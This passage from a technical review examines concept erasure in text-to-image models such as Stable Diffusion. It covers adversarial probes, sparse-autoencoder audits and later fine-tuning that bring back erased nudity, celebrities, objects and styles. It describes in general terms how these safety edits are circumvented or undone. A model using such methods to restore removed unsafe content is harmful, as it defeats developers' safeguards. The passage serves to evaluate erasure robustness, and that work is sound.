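If fine-tuning taught the model to avoid the concept, inputs other than its name should still be able to produce it, and the name should produce a variety of unrelated pictures. If fine-tuning destroyed the concept, it should be hard to produce with any input, and its name should produce much the same substitute each time.

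Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on 13 concepts and generated over 100,000 images. Ten of the concepts were objects, such as a church, a chainsaw and a golf ball, and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. All the edits started from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of the methods were versions of ESD: ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains other parts of the U-Net. UCE was the third. The remaining four work as follows:

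- RECE repeats a closed-form edit like UCE's to catch text vectors that still produce the concept.
- STEREO searches for such inputs first and then trains the model against them.
- Gradient ascent directly lowers the likelihood of the concept.
- Task Vector trains the model to produce the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

None of the seven methods trains a LoRA. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, as reported in the 2025 preprint. "Searched input" means the researchers looked for a text vector that would produce the concept. "Started image" means the unedited model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps. "Added noise" means they made the sampling more random and kept the most similar image from several attempts. The last column covers unrelated concepts, so a high value there is good.

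| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Started image | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
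| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to remove the concept when tested with ordinary prompts. With an input found by search, the concept returns at rates from 0.6% to 71.2%, depending on the method. After UCE and both versions of ESD, it returns under every probe, which is consistent with the model avoiding the concept rather than having lost it. Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying the concept.

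The methods in between are harder to classify. STEREO resisted added noise and inputs found by search, but the concept returned in a fifth of the images that the original model started and the STEREO model finished. Task Vector resisted that test better, but it still filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when given the painting with part of it masked.

The classifier's scores for these masked pictures cover the whole image, including the unmasked part, so it still recognised the concept in 61.7% of cases after gradient ascent, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. CLIP similarity inside the masked area is more informative. On that measure, ESD-u, the supposed avoidance method, left slightly less of the concept than gradient ascent, scoring 23.9 against 24.8.

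The substitutes that the edited models produced for the concept also support the distinction. As Lu and colleagues strengthened the edit, gradient ascent and Task Vector shifted steadily towards a consistent substitute, while the two versions of ESD changed more abruptly and produced more varied pictures. They acknowledge that this test can mislead, because avoidance can also produce the same substitute repeatedly.

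An erasure rate depends on the sampler as well as on the prompts. With a deterministic sampler, models edited with ESD-u, UCE and ESD-x produced the concept close to 0% of the time. Changing only the sampler, to the ordinary random one of Ho and colleagues, raised the rates to 13%, 17% and 20%, respectively.

The published version adds a probe that guides generation with a classifier, and this probe revealed traces of the erased concept even in some models that had passed the other probes. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods steer away from a concept without eliminating it. That is reasonable for UCE and ESD, but the probes can't measure exactly how much of the concept is left, because their inputs can supply some of it. A text vector found by search can introduce an object that was absent from the model's training data, and an image started by the original model already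 contains some of the concept's layout. Testing a model trained without the concept would have shown how much these inputs contribute by themselves.

The low rates for gradient ascent also have two possible causes. The model may have lost the concept, or it may have become worse at drawing in general. Gradient ascent scored 52.2% on unrelated concepts, against 75% for UCE, which suggests that general damage contributed to the low rates.

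### An audit inside the network

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested whether changing an edited model's internal activity could bring back an erased concept, with the same prompts and weights. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. With these they identified features that had responded to the concept in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and responded more weakly after the erasure. They then added some of the original response to the edited model's activity.

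The audit tested ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE and two newer methods, SPEED and SDErasure, on 13 concepts each, for 78 combinations of method and concept. Eleven combinations had too few images that met the test's conditions, which included successful erasure under ordinary prompts, so 67 remained.

Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if the detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than after a random change of the same kind, and if the difference was statistically significant. This happened in 40 of the 67 cases:

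| Kind of concept | Cases recovered |
|---|---|
| Objects | 21 of 23 |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 of 20 |
| Artistic styles | 5 of 19 |

MACE is the most relevant of the six because it fuses LoRAs into the model. The audit recovered seven of the 12 concepts it could test on MACE, including all four objects and nudity. Nudity appeared in 77% of the test images, compared with 91% for the unedited model. The low rates at which MACE produces erased concepts from ordinary prompts therefore don't establish that it removed them.

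A new test would probably recover fewer than the total of 40. The researchers ran each audit with two rules for choosing layers, which recovered 22 and 37 cases, and the total counts a case if either rule succeeded. They had also seen some test results before settling the design, and they call the results exploratory. In a fresh test on cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with 76% of images in the original test. It found none in the 48 controls, but the difference was still below the researchers' threshold. Human raters, however, judged that 10 of 20 images sampled from the same combination showed both the cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 controls.

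Some recoveries were also incomplete. One output had cat fur but no cat, and in several bicycle images repeated frames took the place of the person the prompt asked for. Nine of the 40 recoveries failed a separate check on whether the scene had survived.

The successes are also hard to interpret because the added response comes from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The edited model can evidently still turn that response into a cat, but the response itself carries information about cats. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of that information the edited weights had kept, and Shi and colleagues leave the question unresolved.

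Failing to restore a concept doesn't prove that it was removed, either. For styles, adding the average difference between the original model's responses with and without the concept worked better than adding a few selected features, and it brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner where the selected features mostly failed.

### Can a low-rank edit delete anything?

The poor results for many small edits might seem to follow from their size. An argument to that effect runs like this:

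1. A low-rank update changes what a matrix does along only a few directions.
2. A concept is spread over many directions.
3. Whatever the update leaves unchanged therefore still contains most of the concept.
4. So a low-rank edit can suppress a concept but cannot delete it.

A low-rank update does act on only a few directions, since a rank-4 update to a key matrix leaves 764 of the 768 input dimensions alone. Whether a concept is spread over many directions has to be tested, and the answer may vary. In the sparse-autoencoder audit, changing ten features at each of three layers was often enough to bring back an object, but most styles were easier to bring back with a change that wasn't limited to a few features.

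The general conclusion fails because a rank-one edit can destroy everything that a matrix did with a given direction. Carter's closed-form edit does exactly that. If a is a vector of length 1 that points from the neutral word's vector to the concept's, the edited matrix is

W′ = W(I − aaᵀ)

The change is −Waaᵀ, which has rank one as long as Wa isn't zero. Since aᵀa = 1, the new matrix gives W′a = Wa − Wa = 0. Take

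W = [2 1; 0 3] and a = (1, 0)

where the semicolon separates the rows. The edited matrix is [0 1; 0 3]. Before the edit, the inputs (5, 1) and (7, 1) gave the outputs (11, 3) and (15, 3). Now both give (1, 3). No later layer can tell from this output whether the first number was 5 or 7, and the edited matrix no longer contains the column that made the difference.

Another rank-one edit to the same matrix destroys nothing. Suppose a developer wants to redirect a to an anchor b = (1, 1), for which W gives (3, 3). The matrix

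W″ = W + W(b − a)aᵀ = [3 1; 3 3]

does this, because W″a is also (3, 3). The original output for a was (2, 0), and W″ still produces it for the input (1, −1). The edit has moved the old output to a different input, much as a model can lose a word and keep the look. This helps to explain why a searched text vector can defeat an edit that works perfectly for the concept's name.

Both edits have rank one, so rank alone doesn't determine whether an edit deletes a concept or suppresses it. A high rank doesn't guarantee deletion either. ESD-x can change the cross-attention matrices in any direction, yet an input found by search brought the concept back in 65.9% of images.

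Deleting a direction from one matrix can also leave much of the concept in the model. An edit to one of the 32 key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention leaves the other 31 unchanged. Where a matrix has fewer outputs than inputs, another text vector can usually produce the output that a used to produce, even after the projection. Related words may also lead to the same picture, and the edit does not change the weights of the layers that draw it.

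A low-rank edit can therefore delete a concept only if it covers the weights that store it. The best evidence that location matters comes from the two versions of ESD, which share an objective but train different weights. The concept returned for 65.9% of searched inputs under ESD-x, which trains only cross-attention, and for 31.8% under ESD-u, which trains other parts of the U-Net. In the sparse-autoencoder audit, cats came back in 74% of images under ESD-x and 10% under ESD-u.

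The sparse-autoencoder audit recovered bicycles in every test image under both versions, so leaving cross-attention alone doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Neither audit establishes where a complete concept is stored.

### Merged and detachable adapters

A developer who has trained an erasure LoRA can supply it separately or merge it into the weights. The calculation is the same in both cases:

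(W0 + BA)x = W0x + BAx

Apart from rounding errors, the model generates the same images whether the adapter is merged into its weights or loaded separately, so merging can't turn suppression into removal.

Merging does change what a user can undo. With a separate adapter, the user can restore the original model by leaving out BA and running W0. After merging, the user has only the sum, and can't recover W0 from it alone, just as 7 could be 5 + 2 or 4 + 3.

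That protection does little if the original model is public, because anyone who wants the erased concept can download Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead. The same is true of an edit that really deletes something. W(I − aaᵀ) has lost the output Wa, but the public copy of W still contains it. A user with both models can also subtract their weights to obtain the merged update, as researchers have done to study what a safety adapter learned. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that the edited weights can even reveal which concepts a developer erased.

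Merging is more useful when a company trains its own model and releases only the version with the concept erased. Users then have no original to return to and no adapter to remove. They can still fine-tune the released weights, so the protection lasts only as long as the erasure survives further training.

If the company keeps the model on its own servers, users can't remove an adapter whether it is merged or not. Hosting therefore suits DyME and Gaussian Core LoRA, whose updates depend on the prompt and so can't be merged. Users who downloaded such a model would get the original weights along with the adapters, and could run it without the erasure.

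## What later training does to an erased concept

An erased concept can come back after later training that wasn't meant to restore it. For example, a released model that had a celebrity's face erased might draw it again after someone trains it on pictures of other celebrities or on cartoons. Researchers call this resurgence. Two groups measured it in 2024, and their results depend heavily on the erasure method and the later training data.

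### Seven methods and some harmless training

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then trained the edited models on harmless images and measured how often each concept appeared before and after this training. Four of the methods were ESD, SDD, UCE and MACE. The other three also retrain the model's weights. SalUn and SHS (Scissorhands) first find the weights that matter most for the concept and retrain those, while EraseDiff treats erasure as a two-level optimisation problem.

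Each method faced up to four tasks:

- Celebrities: the method had to erase 100 named people, and a detector published by Giphy checked whether they were recognisable.
- Copyright: it had to erase Iron Man, and a vision-language model judged whether he was in the picture.
- Objects: it had to erase automobiles, ships and birds together, with CLIP as the classifier.
- Unsafe content: it had to erase hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, which a classifier called Q16 looks for.

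The later training in the celebrity task was modest, with 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. It used LoRA for every method except UCE, whose edited models received full fine-tuning. The table below shows the celebrity results, with scores averaged over three random seeds. The last column gives the recovered share, the part of the erasure that later training undid.

| Method | After erasure | After later training | Recovered share |
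|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 | 0.950 | 95% |
| SDD | 0.556 | 0.965 | 94% |
| SalUn | 0.363 | 0.939 | 92% |
| SHS | 0.075 | 0.893 | 89% |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 | 0.693 | 70% |
| MACE | 0.042 | 0.391 | 37% |
| UCE | 0.001 | 0.004 | under 1% |

The recovered share compares the rise after later training with the fall that the erasure had achieved:

recovered share = (score after later training − score after erasure) / (original score − score after erasure)

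For ESD, with an original score of 0.99, this is

(0.950 − 0.144) / (0.99 − 0.144) = 0.806 / 0.846 ≈ 95%

The same sum gives 0.349 / 0.948, or 37%, for MACE and 0.003 / 0.989, or 0.3%, for UCE.

The original score of 0.99 is an approximation, because Suriyakumar and colleagues did not measure the original model on their own prompts. They cite an earlier finding by MACE's developers that the Giphy detector correctly identifies more than 99% of the celebrity pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates. The exact value makes little difference. If the original score were 0.97, ESD's share would be 98%, MACE's 38%, and UCE's still under 1%.

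The share can mislead when the erasure was weak. SDD had removed less than half of the celebrities' likenesses, so its 94% is a share of a fairly small loss. EraseDiff's share is lower, at 70%, but its score rose by 0.69, compared with 0.41 for SDD. The final score therefore also matters when choosing a method, and by that measure only UCE kept nearly all the celebrities out.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found similar results for the three methods they tried on Stable Diffusion 2.1. ESD's celebrity score went from 0.291 to 0.929, SDD's from 0.804 to 0.934, and UCE's from 0.002 to 0.004.

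### Objects, Iron Man and unsafe content

The other three tasks show how much durability depends on the concept. Each cell gives the score before and after later training on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Objects | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.000 → 0.355 | 0.000 → 0.100 | – |
| SalUn | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
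| SHS | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| EraseDiff | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| MACE | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

SDD has no result for unsafe content because the erasure left the model unable to generate any usable images.

EraseDiff shows most clearly why a method shouldn't be judged by its score at release. It erased the three objects almost perfectly, but after further training on a few dozen pictures of things like bees, roses and lobsters, the model drew the erased objects in almost every image.

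MACE did not resurge on objects. Its score fell slightly, from 0.045 to 0.033, although Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a modest resurgence in all four tasks. Its score also barely changed on unsafe content. MACE did worst on the celebrity task, so the 37% there is a poor guide to its general behavior.

Iron Man returned less often than the celebrities did, but this test used only five prompts and its results are noisy. MACE's score rose from 0.100 (spread 0.100) after erasure to 0.267 (spread 0.167) after later training, but the ranges overlap. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, ESD's score for Iron Man stayed at zero.

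UCE's stability on unsafe content is less impressive because UCE left most of that content in place. After the erasure, 64.9% of images were still unsafe, so there was less to come back. The study gives no original score for this task. If it was about 0.87, close to the highest scores after later training, that training restored roughly 10% of what UCE had removed, 7% of what MACE had and 91% of what ESD had. MACE's erasure would then be at least as durable as UCE's and much more complete. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, UCE's score rose more, from 0.652 to 0.715.

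The more celebrities or objects ESD had erased from a model, the more sharply they returned. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no such pattern for the other six methods.

### How unrelated was the training?

None of the later training images shows an erased person or object, and Suriyakumar and colleagues describe them as seemingly unrelated to the erased concepts, but some show similar subjects. The model that had lost 100 celebrities was trained on ten other celebrities, and the one that had lost Iron Man was trained on characters such as Gandalf and SpongeBob. In the celebrity task, the new images train the model to produce a recognisable face when given a famous name, which the erasure had tried to prevent for 100 names. The researchers' theory, worked out for a simplified linear model, predicts that an erased concept will return to some degree whenever the new training overlaps with it.

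The training pictures were also generated, not photographed. If the original model produced them, training on them would make the edited model draw faces in general more like the original again.

The experiment is realistic because people who customise an image model often teach it a new face. A developer who has erased some faces should therefore expect this kind of training. But the experiment can't show that other kinds of further training would have the same effect.

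*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of unrelated training. The researchers, at KAIST in South Korea, are a different group from the team behind PAIR. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on one of three sets of cartoon images. The Pokémon set contains no people, and the Naruto set, from a Japanese manga series, contains clothed people. The third set came from Danbooru, an image board for Japanese-style illustration. The researchers excluded explicit pictures from it, but some suggestive ones remained.

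Nudity returned after training on each of the three datasets. With ESD and full fine-tuning, 11.5% of images showed exposed body parts after the erasure. That share rose to 17.8% after training on Pokémon, 24.3% after Naruto and 40% after Danbooru, compared with 56.5% for the original model. Training on the Pokémon pictures undid some of the erasure even though they contain no human bodies, and the effect was much larger with pictures closer to the erased concept.

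When Kim, Choi and colleagues trained the unedited model on the same three sets, its nudity rate fell to an average of 50.8%. This helps rule out the possibility that cartoon training makes any model produce more nudity, so the rise in the edited models must come from the loss of the erasure.

The KAIST group also prompted FLUX Dev for portraits signed by the artist, before and after training it on Pokémon pictures. Signatures appeared in 3% of images before the training and 25% after, although the training pictures had none. This resembles resurgence, but Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, has not published how it trained the model, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it had suppressed signatures on purpose.

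### How little training is enough

Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the amount of later training for one model, from which MACE had erased ten celebrities. With 50 training images and the usual 1,000 steps, the erased celebrities were recognisable in about 16% of images. With 250 images and only 20 steps, they were recognisable in about 12%. Using more images or more steps raised the percentage. Customising a model usually takes hundreds of steps, which is well within the range where resurgence occurs. They did not repeat this test for the other methods.

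In the KAIST experiments, Kim, Choi and colleagues trained models on sets of 5 to 848 Pokémon images. Larger sets led to more unsafe images by the end of training, and some SDD models reached 70%. With small sets, unsafe images appeared early and then became rarer because the model began to copy its few training pictures. A developer who checked such a model only at the end of training could miss the period when it was least safe.

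Kim, Choi and colleagues tracked nudity and the match to the Pokémon style in the model's images during training. Nudity rose quickly, before the model had learned to draw cartoons, while the style match improved slowly. This happened with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Even if a user stops training as soon as the new style looks right, the erasure will already have weakened.

### Erased concepts in pictures nobody asked for

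In most of these tests, researchers prompt the model for the erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues also looked for cases in which the concept appears without being requested, which they call incidental resurgence. In one example, MACE had erased automobiles, but after later training, a prompt for an airplane produced a picture with a car in it.

Such cases were rare. Across 2,000 prompts for objects the model was supposed to keep, the highest rate was 0.77% (about 15 images), for SDD with five erased objects. MACE's rates were 0.3% and 0.4%. SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff had no such cases, even though most of their erased objects came back when the prompt named them.

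Some of these cases may not be resurgence. The researchers counted an image if the edited model had not shown the erased object before the later training but did afterwards. But an airplane picture can reasonably include a car, and the original model presumably draws one occasionally. The researchers don't report how often it does, so the rate of cars that would surprise users could be even lower.

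The problem is more serious for nudity. Kim, Choi and colleagues included prompts that describe people without asking for anything explicit. After SDD with LoRA, 1% of these prompts produced an image with exposed body parts. Later training raised this to 5% with Pokémon, 7% with Naruto and 19% with Danbooru. The unedited model's rate was 14%, or 23% after training on Danbooru, so for users who don't ask for explicit images, the erased model trained on Danbooru was hardly safer than one that had never been edited.

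These figures come from an automatic detector that gives many false alarms. The KAIST group notes that it can mistake round objects such as balls and fruit for body parts, and advises against reading much into small differences. Such errors could account for some of the rise from 1% to 5%, but they don't as easily explain the rise to 19%.

### Does a LoRA erasure last less long than a full one?

A LoRA changes a weight matrix in only a few directions, so it would be natural to expect later training to undo it more easily. Kim, Choi and colleagues compared the two with ESD as the erasure method and Pokémon as the later training. The figures are the share of images that a classifier considered unsafe, which was 73.6% for the original model:

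| Erasure | Later training | Before | After | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 9.2% | 13.6% | 7% |
| Full | LoRA | 9.2% | 8.9% | none |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.9% | 20.0% | 23% |

The LoRA erasure removed more of the concept at first, but more of the concept returned after later training. The last two rows are the most useful comparison because the later training used LoRA in both, but only the erasure done by full fine-tuning survived it. The table has no row for a LoRA erasure followed by full fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether combining two LoRAs caused the failure.

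The wider results are less clear. The next table compares models that used full fine-tuning for both stages with models that used LoRA for both, averaged over all three cartoon sets. "Harmful images" are those that Q16 classifies as inappropriate. The Van Gogh score is the CLIP similarity between the images and the titles of his paintings.

| Concept and method | Full: before → after | Recovered | LoRA: before → after | Recovered |
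|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 11.5% → 27.4% | 35% | 4.5% → 17.1% | 24% |
| Nudity, SDD | 4.3% → 24.8% | 39% | 3.7% → 29.1% | 48% |
| Harmful images, ESD | 46.9% → 65.3% | 52% | 41.4% → 66.6% | 62% |
| Van Gogh, ESD | 0.173 → 0.224 | 37% | 0.171 → 0.199 | 20% |

Erasure with LoRA was more durable in two of the four comparisons and less durable in the other two. For nudity erased with ESD, the result is the reverse of the one in the earlier table. The choice of later training data explains part of the reversal. On Pokémon alone, the rate of unsafe images in the second test rose by 7.5 points with LoRA and by 6.3 points with full fine-tuning. On Naruto and Danbooru, it rose more with full fine-tuning. The two tests also used different prompts and different ways of detecting unsafe images.

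It is hard to attribute either result to LoRA's low rank because the training settings also differed. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights. For the later training, Kim, Choi and colleagues used a rate ten times higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and they also observed that higher rates bring the erased concept back sooner. When they erased nudity and harmful content with ESD, they again used a rate ten times higher for LoRA, and trained it for longer. They suggest that such aggressive removal may make an erasure more fragile. If so, the fragility would come from the training settings rather than the low rank of the update.

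The erasures of SDD and of Van Gogh's style used the same learning rate with LoRA as without. LoRA made the erasure less durable for SDD and more durable for Van Gogh's style, so these cases don't settle the matter either. None of the comparisons varies the rank of the erasure. The other study's results also count against any simple rule, because models erased with MACE, which fuses LoRAs, recovered only 37% of the lost celebrities, while those erased with ESD recovered 95%. MACE's closed-form edit may explain some of that difference.

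The evidence therefore shows that a LoRA erasure can look better at release and worse later, but not that LoRA erasures are less durable in general. In the Pokémon test, the LoRA version produced less than half as many unsafe images as the full version at the start (3.9% against 9.2%), but about 50% more by the end (20% against 13.6%). The group's remedy, Modular LoRA, removes the safety adapter during later training and puts it back afterwards.

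### Edits under four kinds of fine-tuning

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the edit fixed and varied the later training, using full fine-tuning, LoRA, DoRA or DreamBooth. DreamBooth teaches a model a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from three to five photographs. None of the edits was a LoRA erasure, so the study shows how later LoRA training affects an edit but not how long a LoRA erasure lasts.

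For unsafe content they applied UCE to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained the result on 1,220 pictures in the Naruto style. Human raters then judged images from 50 prompts. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter had replaced some of the images with black squares, which the raters couldn't judge. The table also includes models that had the same later training but no edit:

| Model | Rated unsafe | Blocked by the filter | Total |
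|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| UCE | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| UCE, then full fine-tuning | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| UCE, then LoRA | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| UCE, then DoRA | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Full fine-tuning only | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| LoRA only | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| DoRA only | 6 | 10 | 16 |

He et al. conclude from the unsafe ratings that later training generally reverses the edit. Unsafe images rose from 2 to 8, 11 and 5 after later training, close to the 8, 14 and 6 for models that never had the edit.

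Some of the newly visible unsafe images may be ones that the filter had been hiding, since it blocked seven images after UCE and none after full fine-tuning or DoRA. If every blocked image counts as unsafe, the edit survived full fine-tuning and DoRA intact, and only LoRA weakened it, reversing about two-thirds of its effect. That assumption is too strong, because the filter sometimes blocks harmless images. LoRA is the only kind of later training that weakened the edit whether or not blocked images are counted as unsafe.

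The researchers also ran the test on FLUX Schnell, where the filter blocked nothing. UCE reduced the number of unsafe images from 11 to 3, and later training raised it to 7, undoing half of the reduction. The unedited model produced 9 after the same training. The differences are only a few images among 50, but they are in the same direction as the LoRA result on Stable Diffusion.

Their claim that DoRA reverses edits most strongly does not fit these numbers, since DoRA left the fewest unsafe images. Another experiment supports it somewhat better. It used ReFACT, an editing method that changes what a word refers to, so that "telephone" might produce a smartphone. Edits of an object's appearance still worked in 82% to 84% of cases after LoRA training and in 75% to 82% after DoRA. Raising the rank of the later LoRA from 4 to 16 made almost no difference.

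A third experiment used UCE to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of six professions. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA each shifted the balance by the same average amount, 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. DreamBooth shifted it by about half as much, 0.057. He and colleagues explain that their version of DreamBooth freezes the model's weights and stores the new subject in an added token. If so, the edited weights never change and the edit should survive. The result therefore does not apply to the more common versions of DreamBooth that train the weights.

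They examined timing closely only once, following a single prompt through DoRA training. The edit failed at about the same time as the Naruto style appeared, by step 800, whereas in the KAIST experiments the erasure failed first. One prompt is too little evidence to decide between the two results, and the two groups used different erasure methods.

### Training on the concept itself

In relearning tests, the model is deliberately trained to bring the concept back, unlike in the training discussed so far. Liu and Zhang found that, after such training, a classifier's accuracy on ten erased objects rose from 0.5% to between 47% and 77% for ESD and from 11% to between 49% and 58% for UCE. Accuracy for the original model was 75%.

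The result for UCE matters most because UCE had lasted so well in the harmless-training tests, where its score for erased objects rose only from 0.023 to 0.030, even with full fine-tuning. An erasure can therefore withstand training on other things but fail when the model is trained on the erased concept. Developers need different evidence depending on whether they are worried about accidents or deliberate misuse.

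Liu and Zhang did not include a model that had never learned the objects, so it is hard to say how much of the objects' return was recovery and how much was new learning. The process reportedly took under seven minutes on one graphics card, but that speed does not distinguish between the two.

### Does it matter which weights the erasure changed?

If later training overwrites an erasure, a method's durability might depend on where in the model it makes its changes. Comparing ESD and UCE tests this fairly well, because both methods changed the cross-attention layers in the main experiments of Suriyakumar and colleagues. Models edited with ESD recovered 95% of the lost celebrities, while those edited with UCE recovered under 1%, so the choice of layer alone can't explain the difference.

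The amount of later training can't explain it either. The UCE model was fully fine-tuned, which could change more weights than the LoRA training that undid ESD. The researchers also tried fully fine-tuning only the cross-attention layers, the part of the network that UCE had edited, and the celebrity scores stayed at or below 0.004. With LoRA, they found no resurgence.

They suspect the difference lies in the edit itself. UCE maps a celebrity's name directly to a broader concept such as "a person", whereas ESD trains the model away from the name's usual prediction. MACE, which falls between them in durability, uses a closed-form edit like UCE but applies it to the words around the name. The conjecture is plausible but has little evidence behind it so far. Nobody in these studies applied the same objective both by gradient steps and by formula, which would show whether the target or the calculation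 makes the erasure last.

The choice of which weights to train still has some effect within a single method. Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the weights that ESD trained when erasing one celebrity and Iron Man. The cross-attention weights mattered most for preventing resurgence, and training all the weights helped only slightly more.

The text encoder is a different case, because much later training never touches it. In the KAIST experiments, for example, full fine-tuning updated every layer of the U-Net and nothing else. AdvUnlearn, a method from 2024 that trains a model against prompts designed to bring the concept back, is one that Liu and Zhang class as working on the text encoder. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, count the weights that various methods change when they erase parachutes from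 Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Method | Linear layers changed | Weights involved | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 6 | 7.1 million | 0.7% |
| UCE | 32 | 19.2 million | 1.8% |
| ESD | 120 | 815.6 million | 76.5% |

AdvUnlearn's total matches a single layer of the CLIP text encoder, which has six weight matrices and about 7.1 million parameters. Training that updates only the U-Net would leave those weights unchanged. The U-Net might still learn to draw the concept from the altered text vectors, but it would have to form that link through new training because it couldn't reverse the edit. The protection would also end once someone trained the text encoder too, or replaced it with the public copy of CLIP.

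## Why an erased concept comes back

If a model generates nudity again after training on Pokémon pictures, it must have kept the ability and the new training must have uncovered it, because those pictures can't teach it what a naked body looks like. Researchers have offered several explanations. The later update may reverse the erasing one, or the new pictures may share features with the erased concept. Erasure may also change the weights so little, or affect such sensitive parts of the network, that ordinary training easily disturbs it.

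### An update that cancels the erasure

Suppose an erasure adds ΔW_safe to the original weights W0, and later training adds ΔW_ft. If ΔW_ft contains something close to −ΔW_safe, it cancels the erasure and the concept returns. Kim, Choi and colleagues at KAIST looked for this with weight arithmetic, which means adding or subtracting an update and seeing how the model's output changes. They erased nudity with an ESD LoRA, then trained another LoRA on Pokémon pictures. Subtracting the Pokémon LoRA from the original model made it draw less nudity, even for explicit prompts, while subtracting the ESD LoRA made it draw more.

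A LoRA that had learned only to draw Pokémon should have little effect on nudity. The group suggests that the Pokémon LoRA "may have acquired the inverse" of the safety LoRA. Their caution is reasonable because they illustrate the arithmetic with sample images and give no rates.

A similar experiment used five pictures of sneakers. One LoRA was trained on them with the safety LoRA in place and another without it, and each was then attached to the original model. With the first, 62% of images were harmful, compared with 32% with the second. Both were trained on the same pictures, so the difference must come from what the first learned in response to the safety LoRA.

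The group's remedy, Modular LoRA, tests the idea more directly, because the new LoRA has nothing to reverse while the safety LoRA is detached. These are the averages over the three cartoon sets:

| Erasure | Before later training | After, safety LoRA attached during training | After, safety LoRA detached during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Nudity, SDD | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
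| Harmful images, ESD | 41.4% | 66.6% | 48.7% |

Detaching the safety LoRA during fine-tuning prevented most of the return. For nudity erased with ESD, the rise shrank from 12.6 points to 1.6. For harmful images it shrank from 25.2 points to 7.3, so reversal may not fully explain their return. If the two LoRAs were of similar size, the result also counts against the idea that any extra update disturbs an erasure. The final model carried an extra LoRA trained on the same cartoons in both conditions, but only the one trained with the safety LoRA attached did much damage to the erasure.

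The timing also fits this explanation, since nudity came back before the cartoon style appeared. The order was the same when the group used the later LoRA without the safety LoRA, so the later LoRA itself seems to learn nudity before the Pokémon style. The group suggests that the model first moves back towards its original weights and then learns the new style. However, they measured nudity as a percentage of images and style as a statistical distance from the training pictures. Which change appears first depends partly on those scales, and this weakens the evidence.

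### Why harmless training would reverse an erasure

A training step moves the weights against the gradient of its own loss. If g is the gradient of the later training loss and u is the gradient of the erasure loss, a small step of size η changes the erasure loss by about

−η gᵀu

When gᵀu is negative, a training step that improves the model on the new pictures also raises the erasure loss, which weakens the erasure. For example, with g = (−0.5, 1), u = (1, 0) and η = 0.1, the erasure loss rises by 0.05. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) gives the same explanation but prints the condition with the opposite sign, which would mean that later training strengthens the erasure.

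Such conflicts occur in diffusion models. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes an erasure method, reports that the gradients for erasing a concept and for preserving others have a negative cosine similarity at some training steps. Like the preservation objective, though not identical to it, later training on harmless pictures rewards the model for drawing ordinary things well. If the erasure made the model slightly worse at those things, undoing part of it is a quick way to improve.

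### Reversal and drift in a small network

When an erased concept returns in a large image model, it is hard to tell a directed reversal of the erasure from random drift in the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in two-layer networks. Each network learned a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)", in which each bracketed clause stands in for a concept. Researchers can read from the first layer's weights which clauses a network has learned.

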